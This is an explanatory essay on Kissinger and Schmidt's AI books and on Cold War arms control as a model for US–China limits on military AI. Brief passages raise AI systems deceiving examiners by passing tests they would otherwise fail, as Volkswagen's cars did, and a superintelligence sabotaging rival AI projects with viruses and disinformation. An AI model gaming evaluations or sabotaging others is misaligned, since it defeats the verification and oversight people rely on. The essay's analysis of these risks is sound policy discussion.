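# Kissinger and Schmidt on AI, the Balance of Power and Arms Control

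## The two books and the Cold War ideas behind them

Henry Kissinger, the American diplomat and strategist, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued in two books that rival great powers must manage artificial intelligence together, much as the United States and the Soviet Union came to manage nuclear weapons. They wanted hostile governments to talk regularly about military AI, keep humans in charge of irreversible decisions, and stop the most dangerous systems from spreading. They wrote the first book, *The Age of AI* (2021), with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. In the second, *Genesis* (2024), written with Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, they added the idea that AI might mediate between states. Their most concrete early proposal, which Gardels quotes in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, was that the major powers create "robust and accepted methods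 of maximizing decision time", meaning the time human leaders have to deliberate before an irreversible military act.

Most of this comes from the nuclear diplomacy of the Cold War, in which Kissinger took part.

### The authors and the order of their works

Kissinger was born in Germany in 1923 and taught at Harvard for two decades before he became national security adviser in 1969 and secretary of state in 1973, under Presidents Nixon and Ford. He had made his name in the 1950s with writings on nuclear strategy. According to Gyamba (2026), Kissinger believed at the time that a nuclear war could stay limited. He thought the United States could use short-range nuclear weapons for defined political ends without setting off a global exchange, as long as the enemy was rational, each side made its boundaries clear and diplomacy continued during the fighting. He also preferred realistic arms control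 to disarmament, which he considered utopian.

In office, Kissinger turned to bargaining. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between Washington and Moscow opened in November 1969. Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, led the American delegation, while Kissinger began his own negotiations with the Soviet ambassador, according to History.com's *SALT I negotiations begin* (2009). The talks produced two agreements in May 1972.

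At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Schmidt said that "the reason we're safe today" is the doctrine that Kissinger and his colleagues developed in the 1950s. This seems to give his co-author too much credit for the nuclear peace. In the 1950s Kissinger was arguing that the United States could fight with nuclear weapons without losing control. The restraint that the two AI books present as a model came mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, once each superpower knew that the other could destroy it.

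Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and then was its executive chairman. He later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and which delivered a 756-page report in 2021. In the same lecture he said the commission had found that the United States was still slightly ahead of China, but that China was catching up very quickly. The commission recommended more research and closer work with allies. Schmidt therefore came to arms control with a concern for competing with China, and he kept that concern. He told the same audience that China was "a peer", and he approved of the first Trump administration's limits on China's access to advanced chip-making equipment.

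The other two co-authors brought technical and corporate experience. Huttenlocher was the first dean of the Schwarzman College of Computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Mundie spent 22 years at Microsoft and retired in 2014 as its chief research and strategy officer. He also served under three presidents on advisory councils on telecommunications security and science.

The collaboration began when Kissinger was about to skip a conference session on AI and Schmidt, whom he barely knew, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in. The speaker described a program that was teaching itself the board game Go. Bove (2023), in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*, places this at the 2016 Bilderberg Conference, a private transatlantic forum, but Kissinger wrote in 2018 that it happened "three years ago", which would make it 2015. Informal discussion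 groups followed, and then Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher began meeting regularly as a smaller group.

The main works appeared in this order:

- June 2018: Kissinger publishes the essay "How the Enlightenment Ends" in The Atlantic.
- November 2021: Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher publish *The Age of AI*.
- October 2023: Kissinger and Graham Allison, a professor of government at Harvard, publish "The Path to AI Arms Control" in the journal Foreign Affairs, calling for talks between the American and Chinese presidents.
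- November 2023: Kissinger dies, aged 100.
- November 2024: *Genesis* appears.

In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, Kissinger worried mainly about human reason. He feared that AI might misread its instructions, change how people think, or reach results that nobody could explain. He proposed a presidential commission of eminent thinkers. He did not discuss nuclear weapons or arms control, and he named no rival power. By May 2023 he was drawing the nuclear comparison himself. Bove reports that he told CBS in an interview, "I am now trying to do what I did with respect to nuclear weapons". He also called AI "a totally new problem intellectually", because in earlier arms races one could at least form a plausible theory of how to prevail.

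*Genesis* goes further into the future and needs two more terms. Superintelligence is AI that is more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior fit what humans intend and value.

### Balance, deterrence and mutual destruction

A balance of power is a distribution of strength among states in which none can dominate the rest. Kissinger's diplomacy of the early 1970s is a fair example. The Soviet Union and communist China had become enemies, trading verbal attacks and disputing their border, and Washington opened relations with Beijing. Moscow now faced two hostile powers that were talking to each other, which gave it one more reason to settle with the Americans. Kissinger applied the same principle to AI. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that the United States still could not accept another country's hegemony, though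 the meaning of hegemony and the ways of resisting it were changing.

A state deters an attack by threatening a rival with more harm than it could gain from attacking. The state must have the means to carry out the threat and show that it is willing to. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, shows how deterrence can restrain even the stronger side. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Kissinger and Allison cite the American intelligence estimate of the time that Soviet retaliation might still have killed 62 million Americans if President Kennedy had launched a successful first strike.

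In the following years the arsenals grew until neither side could hope to escape destruction in a nuclear war. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. A large arsenal that an enemy can destroy on the ground deters very little and may tempt the enemy to strike first. Both superpowers therefore spread their weapons across submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, so that if one proved vulnerable, the others could still retaliate. By Kissinger and Allison's count, the two arsenals held more than 60,000 weapons at their peak. They describe MAD as "mutual assured vulnerability" and say that both governments tried to get out of it before accepting that they could not.

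Arms control developed alongside this. The term covers formal or tacit limits that rivals accept on weapons, their testing or their use. Rivals can accept such limits without trusting each other or having equal numbers of weapons. The 1972 interim agreement on offensive weapons froze the United States at 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union at 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Some earlier limits had narrower aims. For instance, the superpowers stopped testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere to protect their own citizens from fallout.

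The ideas took years to become policy. Kissinger recalled seminars at Harvard, MIT and Caltech whose concepts were later used in arms control. In 2021 he complained that nothing similar existed for AI, either within the United States or between the United States and China. Schmidt wanted the conversation about AI to come before a disaster, whereas the nuclear strategists had done their thinking after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

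### The Baruch Plan and the spread of the bomb

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was far more ambitious than any that followed, and it failed within months. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, endorsed a report that drew heavily on the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's ideas. It called for an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, run or license nuclear facilities, and inspect for secret weapons work. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added that violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

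The Soviet Union would have lost its main protection in a body where it expected to be outvoted. Five days after Baruch's speech of 14 June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and working out the checks afterwards. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working, so each government was in effect asking the other to take the risk first. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes six months in which neither side showed any inclination to change its position, while the Soviet Union continued work on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

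How much blame each side deserves is still open to argument. Kissinger and Allison mention the American offer and Gromyko's refusal but leave out the veto and the order of steps, which makes the offer look more generous than it was. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, covers Oppenheimer's view in more detail. Oppenheimer thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but he also called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" and faulted Washington for going through UN forums instead of approaching the Soviet leadership directly. Kissinger would later recommend a similar direct approach for AI.

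Because international ownership of nuclear materials was out of reach, the superpowers settled for nonproliferation, the effort to stop a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups. Their interests overlapped here because every new nuclear state was a possible threat to both. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology if they promised not to build weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, could oversee nuclear materials but not own them. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan among the countries that accepted help with peaceful nuclear technology and later built bombs.

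The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, turned the promise into a general rule. Kissinger and Allison count 186 countries that have pledged under it not to develop nuclear arsenals, and in 2023 they counted only nine nuclear-armed states. In return for the pledge, the states that already had nuclear weapons agreed to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race. According to NTI, President Johnson announced on the day of the signing that Washington and Moscow had agreed to discuss limiting their offensive and defensive strategic weapons.

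### Why the 1972 treaty limited defences

Two enemies may agree not to protect themselves because of a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe, so they respond in kind. Anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads, were the standard example. In 1967 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that such defences could provoke an arms race and even a first strike against the country building them. Kosygin rejected the argument, according to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

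To illustrate McNamara's point with invented numbers, suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one of them builds 150 interceptors. The interceptors would be nearly useless against an attack by all 1,000 missiles. But if their owner struck first and destroyed 900 missiles on the ground, only 100 would be left to retaliate, and the interceptors might stop most of them. The other country would therefore have to treat the interceptors as preparation for a first strike, whatever their owner intended. It could build more missiles, and in a crisis it might also fire the ones it had before it lost them.

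The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, was meant to prevent that. The Department of State (1972) explained the terms to Nixon in a letter that June. Neither side could build a nationwide defence or lay the base for one. Each could have two sites at least 1,300 kilometres apart, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Defending the missile field fitted the logic well, because it protected weapons that a country would need for retaliation and left its cities exposed. The treaty also banned the development of sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so they would be of little use in guiding a defence of the interior.

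The limits were very low compared with the offensive forces of the time. Each side could deploy at most 200 interceptors. The interim agreement signed the same day started from a base of 656 submarine missile tubes for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union, not counting land-based missiles. Not every submarine was at sea at once, but no permitted defence could have been relied on to stop the missiles left after a first strike. Stability therefore depended on both sides agreeing to remain vulnerable, with each leaving "unchallenged the penetration capability" of the other's retaliatory missiles, in the words of the official narrative, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

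The agreement also needed verification, a way for each party to check that the other was keeping its word. Soviet leaders had resisted foreign inspectors since Baruch's day, so the negotiators relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites, which let each side watch the other from outside its territory. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide what they were meant to observe. A joint commission would take up doubtful cases. This was possible because launchers, radars and silos are large and stay in one place. Kissinger made the same point in 2021, saying that nuclear technology "was large and could be counted".

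The treaty lasted thirty years. The United States withdrew in June 2002 despite Russian objections. Independent experts had also warned that withdrawal would harm strategic stability, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements Were Concluded*.

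## The case for agreed limits between rival powers

The superpowers could bargain over missiles because each had a fair idea of what the other owned and how it was likely to behave. In *The Age of AI*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher argue that AI takes away much of that knowledge. According to Gizmodo, they think deterrence and disarmament both depend on predicting an adversary. A government that makes a threat has to expect its rival to notice and back down, and one that gives up weapons has to expect its rival not to take advantage.

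### Why AI makes a rival harder to predict

An AI system that flies an aircraft or searches for targets may follow a logic that is "inscrutable to an adversary", the authors write, and it will usually act faster than people can think. A human pilot understands a warning shot as a signal to turn back, but a program whose training included no warning shots might treat one as an attack. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Kissinger gave the example of a chess program that taught itself the game within a day and then used strategies nobody had recorded in two thousand years. In a military crisis, the other side might have only minutes to work out what such an unfamiliar move meant.

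Strength is also harder to measure. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, Kissinger reasoned that a cyber weapon loses most of its value once the target knows about it, whereas a nuclear missile still works after its owner has revealed it. Governments therefore have a reason to hide their cyber weapons, even though rivals would need to know about them to judge the balance of power.

The authors add that a state may not know how powerful its own AI weapon is, or exactly what it will do in a given situation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a "hype period" that often comes early in the life of a technology, when people believe it works better than it does. During that period, a government could take risks because it expects its weapons to work better than they do.

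All this may make the Cold War sound more predictable than it was. Gardels writes of the "secure degree of certitude" that Washington and Moscow reached about each other. But Allison, in *The National Insecurity of AI*, recalls that Kennedy put the risk of nuclear war in 1962 at between one in three and even. AI would worsen a problem that the superpowers had partly managed but never solved.

### Why the authors reject a halt

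Kissinger and Schmidt argue that if the United States and its allies stopped developing AI for war because of its dangers, the result "would not be a more peaceful world". Other states would continue, and the most formidable weapons would end up with governments that care less about democratic accountability. Kissinger made a related point about commerce at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said that no country will accept another's monopoly in a major technology, so each side needs "some significant capacity, but not a dominant capacity".

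Schmidt put it slightly differently. He told the same audience that "you'd want to make sure that our country gets there first", referring to machines that might one day outthink people. The Chinese government could say the same, and if both governments act on that aim, neither will accept a balance of power.

The argument against a halt also applies only if the United States and its allies stop alone. It does not show that a halt by both sides would be dangerous, and the authors want the major powers to compete "within a framework of verifiable limits".

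### The agenda of *The Age of AI*

The authors want leaders of rival states to begin regular talks before a crisis forces them to. Negotiators would try to slow an arms race and make sure that each side knows "in general terms, what the other is doing". Kissinger valued the old arms control talks partly because, he said, the two sides educated each other, and by thinking through ways to evade a limit they discovered ways to prevent a catastrophe. He also saw a risk that a government that warns a rival about some danger may teach the rival a technique it had not yet developed. When the moderator asked whether China's leaders were open to such talks, Kissinger said he didn't know.

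Kissinger and Schmidt want the leading cyber and AI powers to compare their doctrines, or official thinking about when and how they will use their weapons. Each could then look for points where the doctrines correspond and understand the other's motives and red lines. If two governments learned that both would treat an attack on their early-warning satellites as the start of a nuclear strike, each would know to leave the other's satellites alone, and neither would have had to reveal a weapon. This partly addresses Kissinger's worry about teaching the adversary.

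**Fail-safe reviews.** The authors ask nuclear states to check whether hackers could get into their command or early-warning systems. *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, describes what happened to this idea in the United States. NTI pressed Congress for an independent review of nuclear safety and security. Congress required one in 2022, and the reviewers finished in 2024. A government can do this without negotiating with anyone, which probably explains why this item has seen the clearest progress. Schmidt later told an NTI forum that he had only limited concern about AI in current nuclear systems, because they still relied on floppy disks that are hard to hack. That protection will disappear as the United States modernizes the systems.

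The proposal to maximize decision time is the most original and the hardest to carry out. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had just enough time to judge that the alarm was false.

AI can lengthen this time as well as shorten it. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, raises the possibility that it could give leaders longer. Kissinger and Allison put the flight of an intercontinental missile at 30 minutes. The other figures here are invented. If a government needed 12 minutes to confirm an attack and 5 to get orders to its forces, its leaders would have 13 minutes to decide. An AI system that confirmed the attack in 4 minutes would give them 21.

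The benefit disappears if a cyberattack can disable a command system in seconds, or if militaries use the minutes they save to strike sooner. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to their conventional and nuclear command systems for what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage". The Hoover Institution essay attributes this pressure to the fact that a human override slows a country's response, which may leave it exposed if its enemy operates at machine speed. This security dilemma is why the authors want rivals to slow down together, but they do not say how, beyond asking adversaries to "endeavor to agree on a mechanism". One possible mechanism is a promise never to launch nuclear weapons on a warning alone, since Schmidt called launch-on-warning systems the most important thing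 to worry about.

The authors accept that states may have to automate their defences, but say that people must make any irreversible decision. Schmidt gave the example of a computer that calculates that winning a war means letting an aircraft carrier sink with 5,000 people on board. He said the computer would do it and a human "almost certainly" would not, though he may overestimate human commanders' reluctance. The book is not entirely consistent on this point. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, in his review "Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope" for *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes an early suggestion that commanders might defer to an AI that would sacrifice some citizens to save a larger number. He finds the later treatment of strategic defence more reasoned.

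This idea soon reached official policy. Chris McGuire, who worked for the AI commission that Schmidt chaired, says in ChinaTalk that the commission's 2021 report recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the US government promised to keep a "human in the loop" for such decisions, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a simpler joint statement. The American pledge was easy to make because nobody planned to break it. McGuire recalls that when he first suggested it, defense officials asked why anyone would do otherwise.

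McGuire also wants AI throughout the systems that detect an attack. A president might then have the final say over a choice that software had already framed, but human responsibility would mean little with only a few minutes to question that choice.

**Nonproliferation.** Gardels reports the last item as a recommendation that the states leading in AI should make "a systematic nonproliferation effort backed by diplomacy and the threat of force". This would be the most aggressive part of the agenda, but the "should" is Gardels's own word, and the quoted phrase could equally have come from a sentence asking the powers to consider whether to make such an effort. On this evidence, it would be wrong to cite the threat of force as the authors' settled policy. Kissinger did not repeat it in 2023, when he and Allison relied on negotiation and an international agency.

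### What Kissinger and Allison added in 2023

Kissinger and Allison were more specific about who should meet and when. They begin with three differences between AI and nuclear weapons:

- Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI, and in their race with each other they are likely to give too little weight to national interests.
- Nuclear weapons are physical objects that others can count, whereas AI is digital and its use is hard to observe.
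- AI is advancing too fast for the decades of negotiation that nuclear arms control took.

Kissinger and Schmidt wanted restraints in place before machines begin to set their own objectives. Some experts then expected that to happen within five years, though Schmidt had guessed in 2021 that it would take about fifteen.

They reject three proposals from that year: Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's demand for a global governing body. In their view, these repeat failed nuclear-era ideas such as the Baruch Plan, because each would require leading states to give up some sovereignty. They write that no great power has ever forgone a technology it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

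This is a good argument against expecting one country to stop alone, but it works less well against a mutual pause. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Kissinger and Allison cite with approval, the two superpowers agreed to forgo most missile defences. A six-month pause that two governments agree on would not need a world authority either.

Kissinger and Allison hoped for a bargain between "two AI superpowers". They argued in 2023 that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. Two governments can agree more easily than twenty, so they thought there was a short time to reach a deal before other countries caught up. Allison explained the incentive the following year by pointing to the Cold War. Each superpower would have preferred to be the only nuclear power, or failing that one of two, and then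 one of a few. The enemies therefore shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. He cited this history in response to American strategists who call AI talks with China "a fool's errand".

The plan starts in the United States, where the president and Congress would set up a national commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and intelligence. The commission would propose mandatory safeguards, including continuously assessing the computing power needed to train advanced models and stress-testing each model for extreme risks before release. Each major AI company would also create a group to study the human and geopolitical effects of its work.

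Under Kissinger and Allison's proposal, Biden and Xi would meanwhile meet privately, perhaps right after the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco in November 2023. Each would explain how he personally judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how he was stopping domestic companies from exporting risks. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists would prepare the next round of talks. The two men modeled this group on Track II diplomacy, in which people without official positions explore ideas that governments are not yet ready to endorse. Formal negotiations would follow, at first among countries with advanced AI programs. Eventually there would be an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

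Asking for a global agency is compatible with rejecting a global authority. The atomic agency oversees nuclear materials that states continue to own, so governments keep most of their sovereignty. But its inspectors have physical materials to examine, and Kissinger and Allison, who call the essence of AI "conceptual", do not say what an AI inspector would examine.

In 2024 Allison called proposals to nationalize the leading AI companies "sheer fantasy". He expected that, without a major catastrophe, the US government would be no more successful at limiting AI over the next decade than it had been at limiting social media. If he is right, an American president could sign an agreement with China and then fail to make American companies comply with it.

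### Limits that do not depend on counting

Kissinger and Allison write of the nuclear era, "Where it was feasible to verify what the adversary was doing, constraints emerged." If limits need verification and AI is hard to verify, their plan looks nearly hopeless.

Their history contains a solution, though they do not spell it out. Several of the Cold War restraints they list did not involve counting weapons. The superpowers agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and they told each other how they kept nuclear weapons away from rogue actors. The United States also invented electronic locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right codes and, as Allison points out, wanted the Soviet Union to have equivalent ones. Locks on American weapons made an American president safer even if Soviet weapons had none.

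So each proposal should be judged by what a government loses if it complies and its rival cheats. It loses little by talking, explaining its doctrine, reviewing its own command systems or promising that only humans will authorize nuclear strikes. Schmidt's commission took this view of the promise, according to The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*. The commissioners called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but thought a pledge of human control "could still be stabilizing" even though nobody could verify that either. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) likewise says that verification problems make international agreements in this field unlikely, but that nations can reduce the risks of their own AI use.

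A military that builds in a pause to allow time for decisions may lose badly to one that has secretly removed it. The central proposal of *The Age of AI*, to protect decision time, is therefore among those that most need verification.

Kissinger and Allison also overstate how intangible AI is. They say that its major advances occur "in the minds of human beings", but they count only two AI superpowers partly because only two countries had enough computing capacity, and they want the national commission's safeguards to track that capacity. Computing capacity consists of chips in buildings, and if these are scarce enough to exclude every other country, governments may be able to count them.

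### How reviewers received the 2021 book

Gardels, the editor of Noema, gave one of the warmest assessments of the book, calling it a "seminal primer". He thought it was mainly about how to keep rivals' ignorance of each other from drawing them into war, as he thinks it did in 1914. Nye (2021), the Harvard scholar of international relations, found the book "fascinating". In *Book Review*, written for the US Army War College, Glenn (2023) considered it a good short primer with little new for experts, and identified international agreements on AI as one of its main themes.

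Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman hardly discuss those agreements. Writing in The American Prospect (2021), they treat the book as part of a campaign for the technology industry. They argue that the book presents AI as inevitable so that the public will not notice it has a choice, and presents the big companies as too important to national security for governments to regulate or break up. They point out that most of the book's examples of AI come from Google or companies it bought. They also connect the book to the report of Schmidt's commission, which recommended $40 billion in federal spending on AI, and to a private policy project that Schmidt launched in October 2021. He modeled that project on one Kissinger had led in the 1950s, which called for a vast expansion of US military spending.

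Kissinger and Schmidt's best reply to concerns about Schmidt's interests is their own agenda. They say that no single group, including companies, should control the development of AI, and they ask for limits on some of the fastest and most automatic weapons, which a defense contractor might otherwise hope to sell. Schmidt's interests are a reason to check his claims carefully, but they do not make talks with China a bad idea. The charge of feeding a new Cold War is harder to answer, because readers can find reasons in the same book both to negotiate with China and to outspend it, and the commission's report had already given a figure for the spending.

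Rotenberg also objects to the claim of inevitability. Both reviews quote the authors' warning that people who try to halt AI will only "cede the future to the element of humanity courageous enough" to face it. The authors could answer that AI's arrival is inevitable but that governments can still choose how it is used, since negotiating limits would otherwise make no sense. Even so, the sentence is a poor one because it makes caution sound like cowardice and doesn't distinguish stopping alone from stopping by agreement.

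Rotenberg also complains that the authors neglect rules that already existed. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019. The G20, which includes China and Russia, backed similar guidelines that year, and UNESCO endorsed a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. The UNESCO recommendation came too late for the book, which was published that same month, and general principles do not settle who may launch a missile. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Rotenberg asked the authors how the United States could advance democratic values in AI, and Kissinger replied that a government's first objective towards other governments had to be security. The G20 guidelines still support Rotenberg's complaint, because they show that the rival powers had already agreed on something about AI.

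Rotenberg makes a sharper point about enforcement. Kissinger and Schmidt suggest licensing AI systems that prove their proficiency, but he notes that Volkswagen programmed its cars to meet emissions rules only during tests. A capable AI system might deceive its examiners in the same way, and the same problem would apply to a military system under an arms control agreement.

John Sutherlin, a political scientist at the University of Louisiana Monroe, reviewed the book by Kissinger and colleagues for the military journal Joint Force Quarterly and found it "nebulous". They wrote that governments, universities and companies should aim to establish limits, and Sutherlin responded, "How?" He also asked what would happen to a nation that gave up high-speed computing and relied on slow, fallible human analysis instead. He acknowledged that the book has some merit as a starting point, and that most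 of its frustrations vanish if it is read as a policy briefing.

The agenda Gardels quotes is more definite than the sentence Sutherlin picked, and its answer to his second question is that rivals should slow down together. Kissinger admitted that he had not known even the outline of an answer when the three authors began. The 2023 article proposed a meeting, a commission and an agency, but did not name any military AI system that the United States and China should agree to limit.

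## Genesis on superintelligence, world order and AI as mediator

In *Genesis*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Craig Mundie turn from limits on particular weapons to the danger that one state will build a superintelligence first. They set out much of the argument in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Foreign Affairs the same month. They still want rivals to cooperate, but they doubt the balance of power would survive a superintelligence. They hope AI might make peace where human diplomats have failed.

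### The race to be first

The authors describe a security dilemma that begins before anyone has built the machine. A government that came into possession of a superintelligence would, they think, first want to guarantee that nobody else got one. It wouldn't need a war. The machine could write viruses that quietly ruin a rival's AI project while the rival's scientists look for faults in the wrong places. It could also flood the rival's media with false stories alarming enough to turn the public there against AI. Their precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010 and may have destroyed a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. (Schmidt later made the threat of such sabotage the basis of a scheme for deterrence.)

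A rival has to assume that whoever reaches superintelligence first will try to stop it from following, so it has a reason to hurry, or to sabotage the leader now. The leader can expect that too. Fear of being dominated is enough to drive this competition, even if neither government wants to dominate the other.

Governments could tolerate AI competition more easily if each knew where the others stood, but *Genesis* gives several reasons why they won't know. Companies already train the largest models on networks with no connection to the internet, and some executives expect the work to move into bunkers with their own nuclear reactors. Laboratories may stop publishing, or publish false results that AI has helped them fake. Even with honest information, comparing systems would be hard because a larger model isn't always better. *Genesis* compares small specialized systems to a swarm of drones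 that cannot sink an aircraft carrier but can neutralize it. A country may also lead in one use of AI and trail in another, and a single breakthrough could reverse the rankings.

This uncertainty damages safety. In a hypothetical case, a government that knows it leads by six months can spend four of them on safety tests and still finish first. If its estimate could be off by nine months in either direction, it may be anywhere from fifteen months ahead to three months behind, and any time spent on testing looks risky. The authors expect leaders in that position to "prioritize speed and secrecy over safety".

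Their historical example of secrecy counts slightly against them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on atomic fission, and he correctly inferred from their silence that the United States was building a bomb.

The idea of being first is also problematic. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed *Genesis* on the forum LessWrong in December 2024, quotes a passage about the "weeks, and days leading up to the arrival of the first superintelligence". He is suspicious that the authors seem to expect an arrival distinct enough to date. Their own remarks on measurement strengthen his doubt. If nobody can measure progress towards something as abstract as intelligence, nobody can say on which day a machine became superintelligent. Several laboratories might approach that point gradually and close together, leaving no government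 a clear moment to shut the others out. Fear of a rival getting there first could still do a lot of harm, since governments act on what they believe about rivals.

### What could replace the balance of power

*Genesis* says that the order of states has held partly because of "the inherent equality of the players". This is not literally true, since China was much weaker than the Soviet Union in the early 1970s and Kissinger still used it as a counterweight. A balance of power requires that weaker states be able to combine until no single state can beat them all. A superintelligence might remove that ability. Allies can pool their tanks and missiles, but ten countries without a superintelligence may be unable to resist one even together. This is why *Genesis* says that AI could end the balance of power, whereas earlier inventions only shifted it.

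Genesis raises a second worry, that AI systems might become political and military actors in their own right. The book expects common norms to keep some stability as long as humans lead the major powers, even with AI advisers. Machines have no notion of triumph or honor, two old motives for war, so they might never fight and instead settle disputes by dividing territory according to some complicated calculation. Or they might value an outcome so highly, and individual lives so little, that they continue a war long after people would have stopped it. The book compares this to a chess program that has never learned how a game ends and could play to the last pawn.

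*Genesis* describes four possible world orders. In two of them, states keep control of AI. Either one power dominates and the world settles into "hegemonic stasis", or several states with powerful AI reach a new equilibrium. In the third, the companies that own AI form alliances and take over some of the work of governments, based on digital networks rather than territory. In the fourth, open-source AI, which anyone can copy and run, lets small groups provide for and defend themselves without a state. Some of these groups might be religious, and *Genesis* notes that Christianity, Islam and Hinduism have each outlasted every state in history.

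They don't say which order they think most likely, and two or three of them could exist together. Sean Coleman, who is retired from the US Navy, takes the third most seriously. In *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, his review of the book for American Diplomacy, he calls the influence of private companies perhaps its most compelling theme. He notes that their capabilities often exceed those of individual governments, particularly in poorer countries, and asks whether such companies should count as "quasi-sovereign". If they should, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave out some of the most important parties.

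### A licensing body and a US–China protocol

*Genesis* makes two proposals for cooperation, both of which depend on governments. Mitchell Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, describes both and finds them the most interesting part of the book. Under the first, a supranational body would license the facilities that produce AI, refine the data that goes into it and regulate its operation. Under the second, the United States and China would write a protocol for jointly managing the dangers of AI.

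The licensing body closely resembles the international authority in the Baruch Plan. Kissinger and Allison had rejected that model for AI in 2023, so it's strange that a version of it appeared under Kissinger's name a year later. The Washington Times (2024) reports that Schmidt and Mundie finished the manuscript after Kissinger's death, and the proposal may owe more to them than to him.

Reiss asks how such a body would make its members comply and how it would punish violators. Baruch never found an answer that Moscow would accept. Reiss also asks whether members would automatically receive the benefits of AI if they wanted to use it to suppress dissent. Sharing AI with a repressive government would help its police, but refusing would give that government a reason to build its own AI outside the rules.

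Reiss doubts that two countries competing in so many fields will get far with the protocol, especially while one denies the other its most advanced chips. Even if they did, he asks, would other states accept "a subordinate position in perpetuity"? Most countries accepted something like this in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, so it isn't impossible. But a country can prosper without a nuclear bomb. It would be much harder to persuade India or Brazil to give up the most advanced AI for good, because the same systems that threaten other countries could also run their hospitals and factories.

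*Genesis* doesn't sound confident. It gives humanity a decade "at most" to get this right and says a balance among competing states would take "a Herculean effort".

Coleman thinks that Kissinger disagreed with Schmidt and Mundie. On his reading, Kissinger imagined rules like those of the nuclear nonproliferation treaties, while Schmidt and Mundie warned that AI moves too fast for such rules. Mundie's own remarks make this doubtful. In Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), he calls for the leading governments to control AI together and cites seventy years of nuclear nonproliferation as the model.

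### Why a machine might make peace

AI mediation is the most unusual idea in Kissinger and Schmidt's work. Genesis expresses the hope that AI systems could propose or broker settlements between states and find "globally optimal solutions", because such systems could work more precisely and look further ahead than people can.

They don't explain how this would work, but ordinary bargaining suggests one way. Suppose two states disagree about 20 matters, from fishing rights to the position of troops, and each matter has three possible outcomes. That makes about 3.5 billion possible packages. Diplomats will discuss perhaps a few dozen, most of them close to their starting positions. A machine could search the rest for one in which each side gives way on what it cares about least.

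AI mediation only helps if there is a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. The mediator also needs accurate information about what each government would accept, and a government may get a better deal by exaggerating its demands. This information would be even harder to get in a dispute about AI, because *Genesis* predicts that governments will hide their progress and perhaps fake their research. So AI mediation looks least promising in a conflict over AI, which is the conflict the authors fear most.

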